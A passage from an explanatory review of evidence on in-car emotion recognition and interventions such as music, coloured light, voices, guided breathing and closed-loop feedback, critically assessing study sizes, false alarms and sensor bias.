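| Brain and pulse | 90% | 20% |
| Brain and pulse, average level removed | 60% | 29% |
| Driving plus adjusted brain and pulse | 76% | 49% |
| All of these, with adjusted brain and pulse | 94% | 51% |

The brain and pulse model's accuracy fell from 90% on known drivers to 20% on new ones, barely better than guessing. The 90% was partly an artefact, because the training and test data for known drivers came from different parts of the same recordings. The level of the pulse signal depends on how the headband sits, so a model could recognise the recording without detecting stress. When Gül and colleagues removed the average level of each signal, accuracy dropped to 60% on known drivers and rose on new ones.

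Driving behaviour was the weakest signal for known drivers and the best single one for new drivers. These results may overstate how useful it is, because the researchers had told participants to drive urgently or to look away at a screen, whereas a naturally stressed driver might drive normally.

Yang and colleagues got much better results with new people: 71% from faces, 74% from voices, 42% from words and 82% from all three. Their performers were trying to look and sound emotional, which probably explains much of the difference. Their test group was also only two or three people, a tenth of the 25.

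Accuracy using voice alone fell from 74% in Chinese to 48% in English, and accuracy using all three signals fell from 82% to 78%. Because the English speech was synthetic, these drops combine the effects of a new language and an artificial voice. They are therefore only a rough guide to how well a Chinese-language recogniser would work with English-speaking drivers.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024, without training it on their recordings. It got 58% right from video and 76% when it also had the words. The second figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o had written the scripts. On a separate task, detecting tiredness, it got 38% right, compared with 85% for a small model that the team had trained for the purpose.

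Newer general models aren't guaranteed to recognise emotion better than older or specialised ones. *MultiEmo-Bench* found that GPT-4o could outperform the later GPT-5.1 at labelling the emotions in pictures. A survey, *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), found that general models without further training trailed specialised ones.

All of these driving tests used parked or simulated cars, so the results leave out the effects of vibration, passing shadows or a driver who keeps checking the mirrors. Less controlled conditions can reduce accuracy even when software only has to detect facial movements, not interpret them. Barrett and colleagues report that such software matched human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed images taken from the front, but on everyday images its accuracy fell below 83% and its F1 score below 0.65.

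There is even less evidence on differences between demographic groups. Van Elburg and colleagues excluded eight of their 32 participants, some for inconsistent comfort ratings and others because glasses, a downward gaze or skin tone kept the software from reading their faces reliably. Excluding people protects an experiment's results, but a car on sale has to work for whoever is driving it. Neither Gül and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report accuracy by sex, age or skin colour, and their groups would be too small to compare anyway, so we don't know how much worse these systems work for some groups.

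### How much context and a personal baseline help

Defenders of emotion recognition reply that a system should combine several signals from a driver rather than rely on one, take account of the situation, and learn what is normal for each person. All three help, but by very different amounts.

Combining signals improves recognition moderately. For new drivers in the simulator, adding adjusted brain and pulse signals to driving behaviour raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.49. Adding video as well gave almost no further improvement. In the acted recordings, face, voice and words together scored eight percentage points higher than voice alone.

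Context can help more than extra sensors. When Gül and colleagues gave the driving model information about traffic, daylight and snow, its F1 score for new drivers rose from 0.41 to 0.53. But nearly all the drowsy sessions took place in simulated night, so the model could learn to treat darkness as a sign of sleepiness. The researchers therefore kept this information out of their main results.

Van Elburg and colleagues found something similar when predicting riders' comfort ratings. Predictions from the car's acceleration alone fell within their margin of error 63% of the time, and adding skin conductance raised this to 65%. Every rider had experienced the same few drives, which makes the task easier. Even so, a car's braking may be a better guide to its passengers' discomfort than their skin conductance. That would give a useful estimate of how people usually feel when a car brakes that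 way, but it wouldn't detect how a particular passenger feels.

A personal baseline gives the largest gain. With driving behaviour and adjusted body signals, accuracy was 76% for known drivers and 49% for new ones. A carmaker would need recordings of each owner in different states, such as stressed and relaxed, and someone would have to label them. The simulator figures also come from training and testing within the same recordings, so they don't show whether a baseline still works days later, after a bad night's sleep.

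### What 80% sensitivity means in a car

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms if the emotion is rare. Suppose a car divides 1,000 minutes of driving into one-minute windows, and the driver is angry in 50 of them. The detector catches 80% of the angry windows (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 90% of the calm ones (its specificity). It would then flag 40 angry windows and 95 calm ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

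| | Driver angry | Driver calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the alarms (40 of 135) are correct. A car that acts on every alarm would intervene about once every seven and a half minutes, and about 70% of those interventions would be meant to calm a driver who was already calm.

Overall accuracy does not show this. The detector is right in 895 of 1,000 windows (89.5%), but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 95%.

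The invented figures are not unfairly pessimistic. Gül and colleagues' full model detected 67% of stressed windows in new drivers, and 51% of its stress alarms were correct, in data where about 16% of windows were stressed. Their results imply a specificity of about 88%. If only 5% of windows were stressed, as in the example, about 23% of the alarms would be correct.

Greater specificity would make many more of the alarms right. With sensitivity still at 80%, half would be right at a specificity of about 96%, and nine in ten at 99.5%. Another remedy is to wait for repeated readings. The labelling software that Gül and colleagues used while recording prompted the operator to confirm a label only after it got the same result four times in a row, over 40 seconds. Waiting removes random errors, but it won't help much when the cause of the error persists, as when a driver squints into a low sun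 for half an hour.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the car does next. Holding back a restaurant suggestion would have almost no effect on the driver. Changing the music every few minutes would be irritating, and could even cause the anger the system is meant to detect. Limiting the car's top speed, as Harman's patent allows after calmer music has failed, would need far better evidence than an alarm with a 30% chance of being right.

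False alarms can also make a useless intervention look successful. Suppose the car plays slow music after each of the 135 alarms, the music has no effect, and the detector's errors are independent from one minute to the next. In the 95 false alarms, the driver is still calm a minute later, and the detector will correctly register calm about 86 times. In the other 40 cases, the driver is still angry, but the detector will miss the anger about eight times. The car's log would therefore show the driver calming down after roughly 70% of the alarms.

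## Experiments with music, light and voice

A car's log can show a driver calming down after slow music even if the music had no effect. To test for an effect, researchers choose the music, light or voice themselves, rather than relying on an emotion sensor, and compare people who get it with people who don't. That way, mistakes in recognising emotion can't distort the result.

The experiments measure up to three outcomes: whether people feel better, whether they drive better and whether they like the system. One outcome often improves without the others.

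### Music

Music seems to make healthy people slightly less anxious. Panteleeva, Ceschi and colleagues pooled randomised trials from 19 articles and found that self-reported anxiety fell by 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.55. An effect of that size would make the average listener less anxious than about 62% of the comparison group. Bodily signs of anxiety did not change significantly, so a car that relied on the driver's pulse could miss the improvement.

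Some of the benefit may come from choosing the music. PsyPost's *Study finds listening to music can help regulate mood* (2019) describes an experiment in which the music group picked their own songs, while the comparison group heard a radio show the researchers had picked. The researcher, Groarke, acknowledged that this design can't separate the effect of music from the effect of having a choice. Neuroscience News describes an online experiment that comes closer to separating them. After a stressful task, 200 people heard ten minutes of their own music, music the researchers had selected, or random notes. Both kinds of music sped up recovery compared with the random notes, and people's own music was also associated with more positive emotions. Random notes may be irritating, though, which would exaggerate the benefit of music.

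The evidence is less consistent when people are busy with something else. *Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise* (2025) pooled 59 studies and found that music made exercise feel more pleasant, by about 0.40 standard deviations. Two months later, the University of Jyväskylä's *Music May Not Boost Focus or Mood During Exercise, Review Suggests* announced a review of ten studies. The review's leader warned that broad claims about music's benefits during exercise are not always supported.

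On average, people drive slightly worse with music than without it. *The impact of music on vehicular performance* (Millet, Ahn and Chattah, 2019) pooled 12 experiments, ten of them in simulators. Drivers who listened to music had more collisions and poorer control of speed and distance. Soft music was also associated with worse driving. Tempo made no significant difference, so the analysis does not support the link between tempo and safety behind Harman's patented system, which replaces fast songs with slower ones when a driver seems unstable.

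Haghani (2025) reports in *Music can affect your driving* that fast music made novice drivers worse at spotting hazards, while slow music moderately improved their responses. Haghani also reports that music drivers choose tends to distract them less, and that in several experiments imposed music led to more collisions and violations, especially when the driver disliked it. A car that replaces the driver's song with something soothing is imposing music, so it could make the driving worse.

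*An EEG-based analysis of the effects of different music genres on driving stress* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides much weaker evidence that music calms drivers than its figures suggest. Sixty licensed drivers watched a stressful video at a driving simulator, and 48 of them then heard 30 seconds of joyful, sorrowful, exhilarating or gentle music. Slight stress fell by 42% and severe stress by 45% with gentle music, and moderate stress fell by 50% with joyful music. But no stressed group went without music, so it is unclear how far stress would have fallen without it. With four kinds of music and three levels of stress, each combination averaged only four people.

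In *Psychological Empowerment on the Streets*, a 2026 experiment with simulated self-driving, calm music at 70 to 80 beats per minute went with the largest rise in pleasure and the smallest rise in arousal. However, the experiment paired each kind of music with its own driving scene, so the scene may have produced the difference.

Keeping a driver awake is a separate aim from improving their mood. Haghani estimates that music's alerting effect lasts about 15 to 25 minutes. *Dual-phase effects of emotional music on driving fatigue* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more promising results. In 60-minute simulated drives, positive music delayed fatigue, as measured by pupils and blinking. It also revived drivers who were already tired, most strongly after a spell of negative music. The change in music may have woken them as much as its cheerfulness did.

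### Coloured light

The car in the evening-drive example turned its lights amber to calm an angry driver. Researchers usually choose blue for calming, and some use orange to do the opposite.

*Detecting and Influencing Driver Emotions using Psycho-physiological Sensors and Ambient Light* (Hassib, Braun and colleagues, 2019) tested blue and orange light on 12 people in a stationary BMW facing a projected road. Participants watched gloomy music videos, then completed one easy drive and three stressful ones of six minutes each. One stressful drive had no coloured light, one had blue and one had orange, in varying order. The drivers wore brain and heart sensors, but a timer controlled the lights, switching them on for 30 seconds at a time.

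On a 100-point scale, drivers rated their valence at 48 without light, 53 with blue and 52 with orange. The gain with blue is about a third of a standard deviation. Their arousal ratings rose slightly, from 58 to about 61 with either colour, so they did not report feeling calmer with blue. Their average heart rate was 1.6 beats per minute lower with blue light than without light, but this figure comes from only nine people.

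Hassib and colleagues concluded that both colours of light improved driving. They measured how much the car's position in the lane varied, with a lower figure meaning steadier driving. Over whole drives, the figure was 0.47 to 0.49 metres with or without coloured light. It dropped to 0.28 metres only in the lit segments. Short segments tend to give lower figures because they leave out slow drift across the lane, which may explain part of the drop. If the rest of the drop was real, the drivers must have been less steady when the light was off, since the drive as a whole was no steadier.

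A larger study found the reverse. *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies* (Braun, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) tested 60 BMW employees in a simulator, half of them made angry and half sad. The angry drivers got purple-blue light and the sad ones green-yellow. Lane position varied significantly more with the light than without it. Among angry drivers, the variation reached 0.23 metres, close to the researchers' 0.25-metre threshold for unsafe driving. These two early studies give no good reason to expect coloured light to improve driving.

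The results for mood are better in a room, where people can sit and do nothing. In *Designing for calm* (Guerrier, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), 30 patients waiting for cataract surgery sat under six colours of light for ten minutes each, in random order. Their anxiety averaged 5.6 points under ordinary light and was 2.9 points lower under blue. Their heart rhythm also varied more from beat to beat under blue, which is usually a sign of a calmer body.

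That is a large effect, but blue was not significantly better than green, purple or orange. One table lists average anxiety as 2 points under blue and 6 under green, which is hard to reconcile with the statistical model's difference of only 1.2. Patients could see which colour they were getting, and 24 of the 30 called blue calming, so expectation may have contributed to the effect. Guerrier and colleagues suggest that learned associations with colour may play a part. A home system could still use such an effect if its owner shares the association.

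Other research on rooms gives no simple rule for choosing a colour. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a 2026 review, found 64 groups of studies on lighting in places such as classrooms, offices, hospitals and driving simulators, and the effects depended on the context. *Designing Light for Emotion* reports changes in brain and heart signals under different lighting, but it compared readings from before and after a task, so the task itself could have caused some of the changes. The signals alone also don't show that anyone felt better.

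### A voice that matches the driver

The best-known experiment on car voices tested whether an upset driver would do better with a cheerful voice or a subdued one. Nass, Jonsson and colleagues reported it in *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (2005) and gave a fuller account in *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005).

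Forty adults watched five minutes of either happy or disturbing film clips. The clips had the intended effect, at least at first. On a five-point scale, the group that saw disturbing clips rated themselves at 3.4 for being upset, against 1.6 for the group that saw happy ones. Everyone then drove a set course in a PlayStation 2 racing game while a recorded "Virtual Passenger" made 36 remarks, such as asking how the car was performing. Half of each group heard the remarks in an energetic voice, and half heard the same words in a subdued one.

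Drivers whose voice matched their emotion had less than half as many accidents as the others. They also talked more to the voice and felt more alert. Happy drivers did better with the energetic voice and upset drivers with the subdued one, so trying to cheer up an upset driver seems to have backfired. (Hassib and colleagues later cited the experiment as evidence for a contrasting voice, which is the opposite of what it found.)

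The accident result is fragile because its test statistic (F = 4.10) falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for a study of this design (about 4.11). Matching accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in accidents left after the other factors. Matched drivers also responded faster to a car horn, but not significantly so. Jonsson and colleagues don't report how anyone felt after the drive, so the experiment doesn't show whether the voice affected mood. Even if the accident result holds, it supports matching the voice to the driver's feeling rather than using the voice to change that feeling.

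Braun and colleagues tested voice assistants meant to change how drivers felt. Each of their 60 drivers completed five drives: one with no intervention, one with coloured light, one with an angry or sad face on the screen, and two with a voice assistant. The plain assistant said the driver seemed distracted and offered to turn on the radio. The empathic one said it could see the driver was angry or lost in thought, added that it sometimes felt the same way, and offered to play music.

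Anger and sadness fell most with the empathic assistant, but the difference from the other versions was not statistically significant. The assistant also didn't improve lane keeping or lower heart rate. Braun and colleagues still call it the most effective strategy for reducing negative emotions, a stronger conclusion than their results support.

A voice can also help drivers reinterpret what has just happened. Hassib and colleagues describe an experiment by Harris and Nass in which drivers became less frustrated when a voice told them that other people's actions on the road were unintentional. This seems well suited to anger at a van that cuts in, because it addresses the reason for the anger, but it would be a poor remedy if the van driver had cut in on purpose.

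### Guided breathing, heat and scent

Guided breathing has the clearest effect on the body. In *Just Breathe* (2018), Paredes, Zhou and colleagues put 24 people in a simulator, where half drove and half rode in a self-driving car. In some drives, 41 small motors in the seat sent vibrations up the back for breathing in and down for breathing out. In others, a voice said "breathe in" and "breathe out". Each drive had two minutes of guidance, with two unguided minutes before and two after.

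Breathing slowed from 16.5 to 11.8 breaths a minute and stayed slower after the guidance stopped. Beat-to-beat variation in heart rhythm rose during the guidance but then fell slightly below its starting level. Self-reported stress did not fall significantly. The researchers hadn't made anyone stressed beforehand, so stress may have had little room to fall.

*Just Breathe* reports that the guidance did not affect driving safety. There were no severe lane violations, and hard braking was rare. But mild lane violations increased during the guidance and again afterwards. Tiredness could explain the increase, but this can't be checked because there were no drives without guidance for comparison.

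*Calm Commute* (Balters, Mauriello and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, tested the vibrating guidance in a real car. Twenty-four commuters drove around an empty underground garage, half with the guidance and half without. Each person drove twice, once after stressful mental arithmetic and with heavy metal playing for the first two minutes. In the guided group, breathing slowed by 25% on the stressful drive and 15% on the calmer one. The guided drivers' heart rhythms became more variable than the control group's, but the difference in breathing rate between the groups was not significant. Nobody braked hard or had a serious lane departure, though mild departures rose slightly with the guidance.

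The analysis left out two people whose breathing hardly changed, so its figures describe only drivers who followed the guidance. Following it may also take attention. *Studying Personalized Just-in-time Auditory Breathing Guides and Potential Safety Implications* (Zepf, El Haouij and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that responded to live breathing. The study found that guidance people consciously followed slowed breathing more but also led to more driving mistakes.

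The evidence for using temperature to calm drivers is weaker. Braun and colleagues mention earlier evidence that temperature control can counter high arousal, but one of the two studies they cite concerns tiredness on monotonous drives, a problem of low arousal. That study fits Jaguar Land Rover's idea of cooling a yawning driver better than the idea of soothing an angry one. In 2018, Paredes and colleagues described calming temperatures in cars as speculative and not yet evaluated. None of the driving experiments described here used scent, so they don't provide evidence for the fragrances in GM's patent application.

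### When people like what doesn't help

Drivers in the study by Braun and colleagues ranked the empathic assistant first by a small margin, and it was the only version they found significantly more pleasant than driving with no intervention. However, 17 of the 60 drivers noticed no difference between the two voices, and 12 disliked the empathic one. A company that tested only whether drivers liked the assistant would still have had a reason to choose it, without good evidence that it improved anyone's mood or driving.

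The face on the screen came last. Twenty-six drivers called it disturbing or stressful, and on average it seemed to reduce anger and sadness less than doing nothing. This raises doubts about Picard's proposal that a machine should show people what it has inferred about them. But a full-screen angry face is a crude way to do that, and 12 drivers could imagine a better version with continuous feedback. The Mercedes star, which changes colour with the driver's mood, is subtler, but drivers could also find it disturbing or stressful when it turns red.

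| What changed | Feeling better | Driving better | Liking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching voice (Jonsson and colleagues) | Not reported | Fewer accidents, on the edge of significance | Drivers talked to it more |
| Blue or orange light (Hassib and colleagues) | Slightly more pleasant | No change over whole drives | Most found blue relaxing and orange alarming |
| Coloured light (Braun and colleagues) | No clear gain | Less steady in the lane | A third found it disturbing |
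| Empathic voice (Braun and colleagues) | No clear gain over other versions | No change | Ranked first, narrowly |
| Guided breathing (Paredes and colleagues) | No significant drop in stress | More mild lane violations | 19 of 24 preferred vibration to voice |

Participants preferred vibration, but they had mixed views about using a breathing seat. When Paredes and colleagues asked how likely they were to use it in future, the average answer was 4 out of 7, the middle of the scale, and nine of the 24 thought it should never switch on in their car.

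### Borrowed anger and short drives

Researchers can't wait for drivers to become emotional on their own, so they induce the emotion. Nass and colleagues used film clips. Braun and colleagues had people write about a personal experience and then retell it aloud for five minutes at the start of every drive. Participants feel the emotion strongly enough to rate it on a scale, but it isn't about anything happening on the road. A driver who is angry about an old quarrel may respond to a song differently from one who is angry at the van ahead.

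Induced feelings also fade on their own. In Braun and colleagues' study, anger and sadness weakened even during the drive with no intervention. Without that drive for comparison, every strategy would have seemed to work. Li and colleagues' experiment with 30 seconds of music lacked such a comparison, so it can't separate the music's effect from this fading.

Most of the samples are far too small to reliably detect effects of the likely size. A researcher would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, the size of music's effect on anxiety. Nass and colleagues had ten people for each combination of driver and voice. Hassib and colleagues had the same people try every version, which requires fewer participants, but their sample of 12 was still small. When a small study does find a significant effect, it has probably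 overestimated the effect, because a modest estimate would not have reached significance.

Participants can often guess what the researchers hope to find. Braun and colleagues told their participants at the start that the study compared interfaces that respond to emotion, and all the participants worked for the company whose cars might use one. Hassib and colleagues didn't mention the lights in advance, and a timer controlled them, but several drivers thought the lights were reacting to their body signals. A driver who takes an orange glow as criticism may concentrate harder for a minute, regardless of how the colour affects their mood.

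Politeness is less likely to distort driving measures than mood ratings, but a simulator removes the danger that makes driving measures matter. Drivers in a racing game can crash repeatedly without being hurt. Even the garage used for *Calm Commute* had no other traffic.

The sessions were also short. Most drives lasted between six and 20 minutes, although Hu and colleagues' lasted an hour. A commuter, by contrast, would encounter the same lights and sympathetic voice several hundred times a year. One participant in Paredes and colleagues' study expected drivers to get used to the vibrating seat and ignore it, and suggested limiting how often it was used.

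## Experiments that respond to sensed emotion

In most of the experiments on music, light and voice, a researcher or a timer triggered the action. In a closed loop, a sensor reading triggers it, so an error in the reading also affects what the person hears and feels.

### The loop as two equations

Let *m* be the person's true mood, here valence on a scale from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant). The system has no direct access to *m*. It has a reading, *y*:

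*y* = *g*·*m* + *b* + noise

The sensitivity, *g*, is how far the reading moves when the mood moves. The bias, *b*, is a constant error. A perfect sensor would have *g* = 1, *b* = 0 and no noise. At each step, the system compares the reading with the target state and pushes the mood in proportion to the gap:

change in *m* = *k*·(target − *y*)

The number *k* sets how strongly the system pushes the mood, for example with a slower song or a warmer light. The equation rests on the optimistic assumption that the song moves the mood by exactly the intended amount.

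In an invented case without noise, the target is 0.4, the person starts at 0.2, *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.5. The sensor makes people seem less happy than they are, with *b* = −0.3.

| Step | True mood | Reading | Next push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.275 | +0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.6375 | 0.3375 | +0.03125 |
| Eventually | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |

The system stops pushing when the reading equals the target, so the mood settles at (target − *b*)/*g*, which here is (0.4 + 0.3)/1 = 0.7. That is well past the target of 0.4, but the reading is exactly 0.4 and the system reports success. The error would not appear anywhere in the system's records.

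A bias that leaves people more cheerful than planned may not matter much, but the opposite bias is worse. With *b* = +0.3, the resting point is 0.1, and the person who started at 0.2 ends in a lower mood than if the system had done nothing. The conversational agent PAIR, which estimated arousal more than a point too low after its conversations, has a bias of this kind. A loop that used its estimates to calm people would stop while they were still tense.

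Poor sensitivity also shifts the resting point. With *g* = 0.5 and no bias, the mood settles at 0.8. If *g* = 0, the reading never changes, so the system never stops pushing. In the example, the reading would stay at −0.3 and each push would add 0.35, taking the mood to 0.55, then 0.9, then off the scale. In practice, something else would limit the pushes, such as the maximum volume or the person's patience. If *g* is negative, the reading falls as the mood rises, and each push makes the next one larger.

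A larger *k* closes the gap faster, but it also lets errors in the reading affect the person's mood more. With *g* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and errors that are independent from step to step, the person's mood keeps fluctuating by about 58% of the typical error. Reducing *k* to 0.1 cuts this to 23%, but the loop then needs about seven steps to close half the gap. If each step is a three-minute song, that takes roughly 20 minutes, which is longer than many drives.

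One easy remedy is to occasionally ask people how they feel. If the person in the table says 0.7 when the reading is 0.4, the difference reveals the bias.

### Learning from a score

The fixed rule works only if a designer knows in advance what each action does to mood. A learning system finds out by trial. It plays a song or dims a light, records a score, and updates a running average for that action:

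new average = old average + *a*·(score − old average)

A small value of *a*, such as 0.1, stops one odd result from changing an action's average much. The system mostly repeats the action with the highest average and occasionally tries another, in case the person's tastes have changed. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning.

If an action's score is the rise in the reading, a constant bias does no harm because it affects the readings before and after the action equally. Actions that change the reading without changing the mood do cause a problem. Slow music might raise both a driver's valence and the reading by 0.2. A joke from the dashboard might get a polite smile, which raises the reading by 0.4 but leaves the driver's valence unchanged. The system would end up telling jokes, even though the music does more for the driver's mood.

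A better score would be the driver's own rating, but few drivers will rate every song. Steady driving is easy to measure and matters for safety, but a miserable driver can still drive steadily. Listening time is even easier to measure, but it can increase while the driver's mood worsens. Liu and colleagues built a prototype that gives drivers road warnings and emotional support, and scored it on how well it recognised emotion, identified risks and generated an intervention. A system trained to raise that score would learn to produce suitable messages, whether or not they made drivers feel better.

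### A music player that learned from skin temperature

Researchers have been building music players that respond to sensed emotion since at least 1998, when Healey, Picard and Dabek described the Affective DJ. It stored how much each song changed a listener's skin conductance and used those measurements to choose relaxing or rousing songs. The researchers couldn't show that it worked, possibly because it repeated a few songs so often that it annoyed people.

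Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink (2011), in *Tune in to your emotions*, recount that failure and describe a more careful attempt. They doubted that software could reliably infer mood from the body, so their player skipped that step and steered skin temperature directly. They first tested the link to mood in a laboratory, where 24 people heard either cheerful songs of their own choice or a sad cello piece. Those who heard the sad music had warmer skin, by more than one standard deviation, so the researchers designed the player to lower skin temperature when the goal was a better mood.

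Three men, aged 22 to 27, then worked at their desks with a sensor taped to the little finger. Over nine days, each man heard 27 songs from his own collection nine times. For each song, the software built a curve showing how likely the song was to raise or lower that man's skin temperature.

The software also had to allow for the fact that unusually warm skin tends to cool, whatever is playing. For each standard deviation above a man's average, his temperature tended to fall by 0.24 to 0.68 standard deviations during the next song. Without a correction, a learning system would overestimate the cooling effect of any song that happened to come on when the reading was high. Strong moods probably fade in much the same way, so a car that acts only when a driver seems very angry would face the same problem.

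In the test, each man had four sessions, each with a block of five songs chosen to lower his skin temperature and a block of five chosen to raise it. In the lowering blocks, temperature fell from 0.68 standard deviations above average to 0.58 below. Some of that fall was probably drift back toward average, since it started high, but drift alone shouldn't carry it below average. In the raising blocks, temperature didn't change significantly. By the fourth song, temperatures in the two kinds of block differed significantly, although the analysis treated 22 blocks from only three men as independent.

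Janssen and colleagues call the validation a success, and it was one for lowering skin temperature, but they didn't ask the men how they felt during these sessions. Their evidence about mood comes from ratings the men gave before any of the listening sessions. The men expected the temperature-lowering songs to make them feel better, rating them 0.8 on average on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.4 for the temperature-raising songs. If people can predict which songs will cheer them up, a playlist based on those ratings might have worked just as well without a sensor, but the researchers didn't test one.

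The sessions also used songs selected beforehand, so the player had learned from earlier sensor readings but didn't adjust to that day's. This mattered in one session, when a man arrived frustrated, sad and tense, and his skin temperature moved the wrong way in both blocks. Janssen and colleagues suggest that happy music may have annoyed him, and that the player could have started with neutral songs or let him choose the type of music.

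A closely related player lets the listener choose the target mood, and the listener may even want to stay melancholy. The player can start by guessing each song's value from features such as tempo, then correct it using the listener's bodily reactions (University of Groningen, 2012). If a cheerful song stops working because the person has heard it too often, its value falls. *Directing Physiology and Mood through Music* (Van der Zwaag, Janssen and Westerink, 2013) also describes a player that lets the listener set the desired mood.

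In the Groningen account, melancholy music lowers skin temperature, whereas Janssen and colleagues found warmer skin with sad music. If the direction varies between people or situations, so does the sign of *g*, and a player set up for one case would push the wrong way in the other.

### Music made from brain signals

Newer systems compose music as well as choose it. *MindMelody* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates valence and arousal from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. A language model uses about 1,000 notes on music therapy to plan the tempo, texture and changes in loudness. A music generator then produces ten-second pieces to fit the plan.

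After the person listens, the system takes a new reading and sets its next aim:

next aim = reading + α·(target − reading)

This is the same rule as before, with α in place of *k* and with valence and arousal handled together.

In a pilot study, each participant tried four kinds of music in random order, without knowing which was which.

| Music | Rise in valence, from EEG | Distance from target arousal, from EEG | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
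|---|---|---|---|
| Playlist chosen by a person | 0.18 | 0.17 | 4.01 |
| Generated from text alone | 0.10 | 0.27 | 3.68 |
| Generated from text and a fixed valence and arousal | 0.14 | 0.22 | 3.82 |
| Full system | 0.22 | 0.14 | 4.18 |

The researchers deserve credit for including the human playlist, which is a demanding comparison. The full system beat it by only 0.04. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people took part, so readers can't judge whether chance could explain the difference.

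A more serious problem with the two EEG columns is that they measure success with the same kind of reading the system was trying to change. On a public set of recordings, the system's estimates agreed only moderately with people's own ratings, with concordance of 0.43 for valence and 0.39 for arousal. A constant bias in the estimates would not affect the measured rise in valence, but the generated music could alter the EEG in a way that the software wrongly scores as pleasure, which would make the system appear to work. The helpfulness ratings are better evidence because they came from the listeners. The full system also ranked first on these, again by a small margin.

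Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara (2026) got a much less favorable result with a simpler interface, described in *A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification*. They recorded brain activity at two points on the forehead and estimated valence from the difference between the left and right sides, which some theories link to positive and negative feeling. They averaged this with an arousal estimate to get one score from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy). The readings controlled the music continuously, from slow and sparse to fast and dense, and moved it between darker and brighter scales.

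The researchers asked 22 volunteers to use memories or mental images to make themselves feel happy or sad while they listened to music generated from their own readings. Each person made 16 attempts of 30 seconds. The score did not reliably differ between happy and sad attempts, and the difference didn't grow over the 30 seconds. The instruction and elapsed time together accounted for 0.40% of the variation in the score. The score differed about three times as much between people with and without musical training as it did between happy and sad attempts.

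Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues write that their data do not support a claim of successful emotion decoding. This result would be expected if *g* were close to zero, but they didn't check whether the volunteers managed to feel happy or sad. The volunteers may have failed to do so, or the effort of following the music may have masked the signal.

*Democratizing Music Therapy* (2026) describes a home version in development, in which software turns readings from low-cost EEG devices into a written report and recommends music. Reports on people who gave high emotion ratings contained 11.0 positive keywords on average, against 9.1 for people who gave low ones. The paper presents this as reliable feedback that doesn't depend on self-reports, but the comparison itself relies on self-reported ratings, and the paper calls the analysis relatively coarse. The keyword counts concern the sensing and don't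 show that the recommended music changed anyone's mood.

The music half of the loop needs its own test. *AffectMachine-Pop* (Agres, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator of 1960s-style pop that takes valence and arousal as inputs, so a loop could control it directly. Arousal sets the tempo, between 36 and 130 beats per minute, and valence shapes the chords. Twenty-four listeners rated the emotion they heard in 39 short excerpts, and the researchers concluded that the generator can convey the valence and arousal it is set to. But recognising sadness in a song is different from feeling sad, and many people find sad songs comforting. The researchers left what listeners feel for later work.

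### Strong feelings, quiet bodies

Argasiński's virtual-reality experiment tested both sensing emotion and changing it on the same 20 people, but did not connect the two in a loop. The upsetting events lowered felt valence by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. An aggressive bystander mostly caused anger, an explosion caused fear, and a miscarriage caused sadness and guilt.

The statistical analysis favoured "no change" in felt arousal over "some change" after all six events, but only by a factor of two to four. Skin conductance rose clearly after the explosion and a panicking victim, and less certainly after the aggressive bystander. Heart rate changed reliably only after the explosion and a scream. The miscarriage lowered valence more than any other event but had no detectable effect on skin conductance or heart rate.

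Within individuals, the correlation between changes in valence and in skin conductance was 0.13, which was not significant, so *g* in the equation was close to zero for a system that uses sweat to track how unpleasant someone feels. A better sensor wouldn't help if the feeling doesn't change skin conductance. Argasiński recommends using short questions or people's words and behaviour to control the loop instead.

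The baseline also affected the results. When Argasiński compared the events with sitting at rest, five of the six seemed to raise skin conductance, because people were moving about and busy during the scene. Comparing the events with similar activity showed that fewer of them had a real effect. A car that calibrated itself on a parked driver could make the same mistake and treat ordinary driving as distress.

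The experiment used distressing scenes in a headset, a very different setting from a car or a living room. People also reported their arousal after each event, so a brief spike might have passed by then. The experiment gives a reason to doubt feedback loops based on arousal, but it doesn't show that they fail.

### False heartbeats

Some devices sense the body accurately but give the wearer misleading feedback about it. When the wearer's heart speeds up, EmotionCheck, a watch-like device from Cornell University, taps the wrist slightly more slowly than the heart is beating. Its developer, quoted in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Researchers Create Mental Health Personal Aid* (2018), says a wearer who isn't thinking about it has "the impression that you're actually feeling your own pulse". People judge how anxious they are partly from their bodies, and the device deliberately biases that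 judgment.

*Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention* gives a different explanation, in which the body synchronizes with an outside rhythm. An effect that depends on belief should vanish once wearers know the pulse is false, but a rhythm could still work. In the first laboratory experiment on this kind of feedback, the researchers told participants that the slow vibration was their real heart rate. In the second, they said that it might or might not be. Participants who felt the slower pulse reported less anxiety than people who had no intervention, so full deception may not be necessary.

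Neither explanation requires much sensing. The Apple Watch version taps 30% more slowly than the heart beats, so a pulse of 90 beats per minute produces 63 taps a minute. But it never taps faster than 65 times a minute, so the reading makes no difference when the pulse is above about 93, which is when an anxious person would most need the taps.

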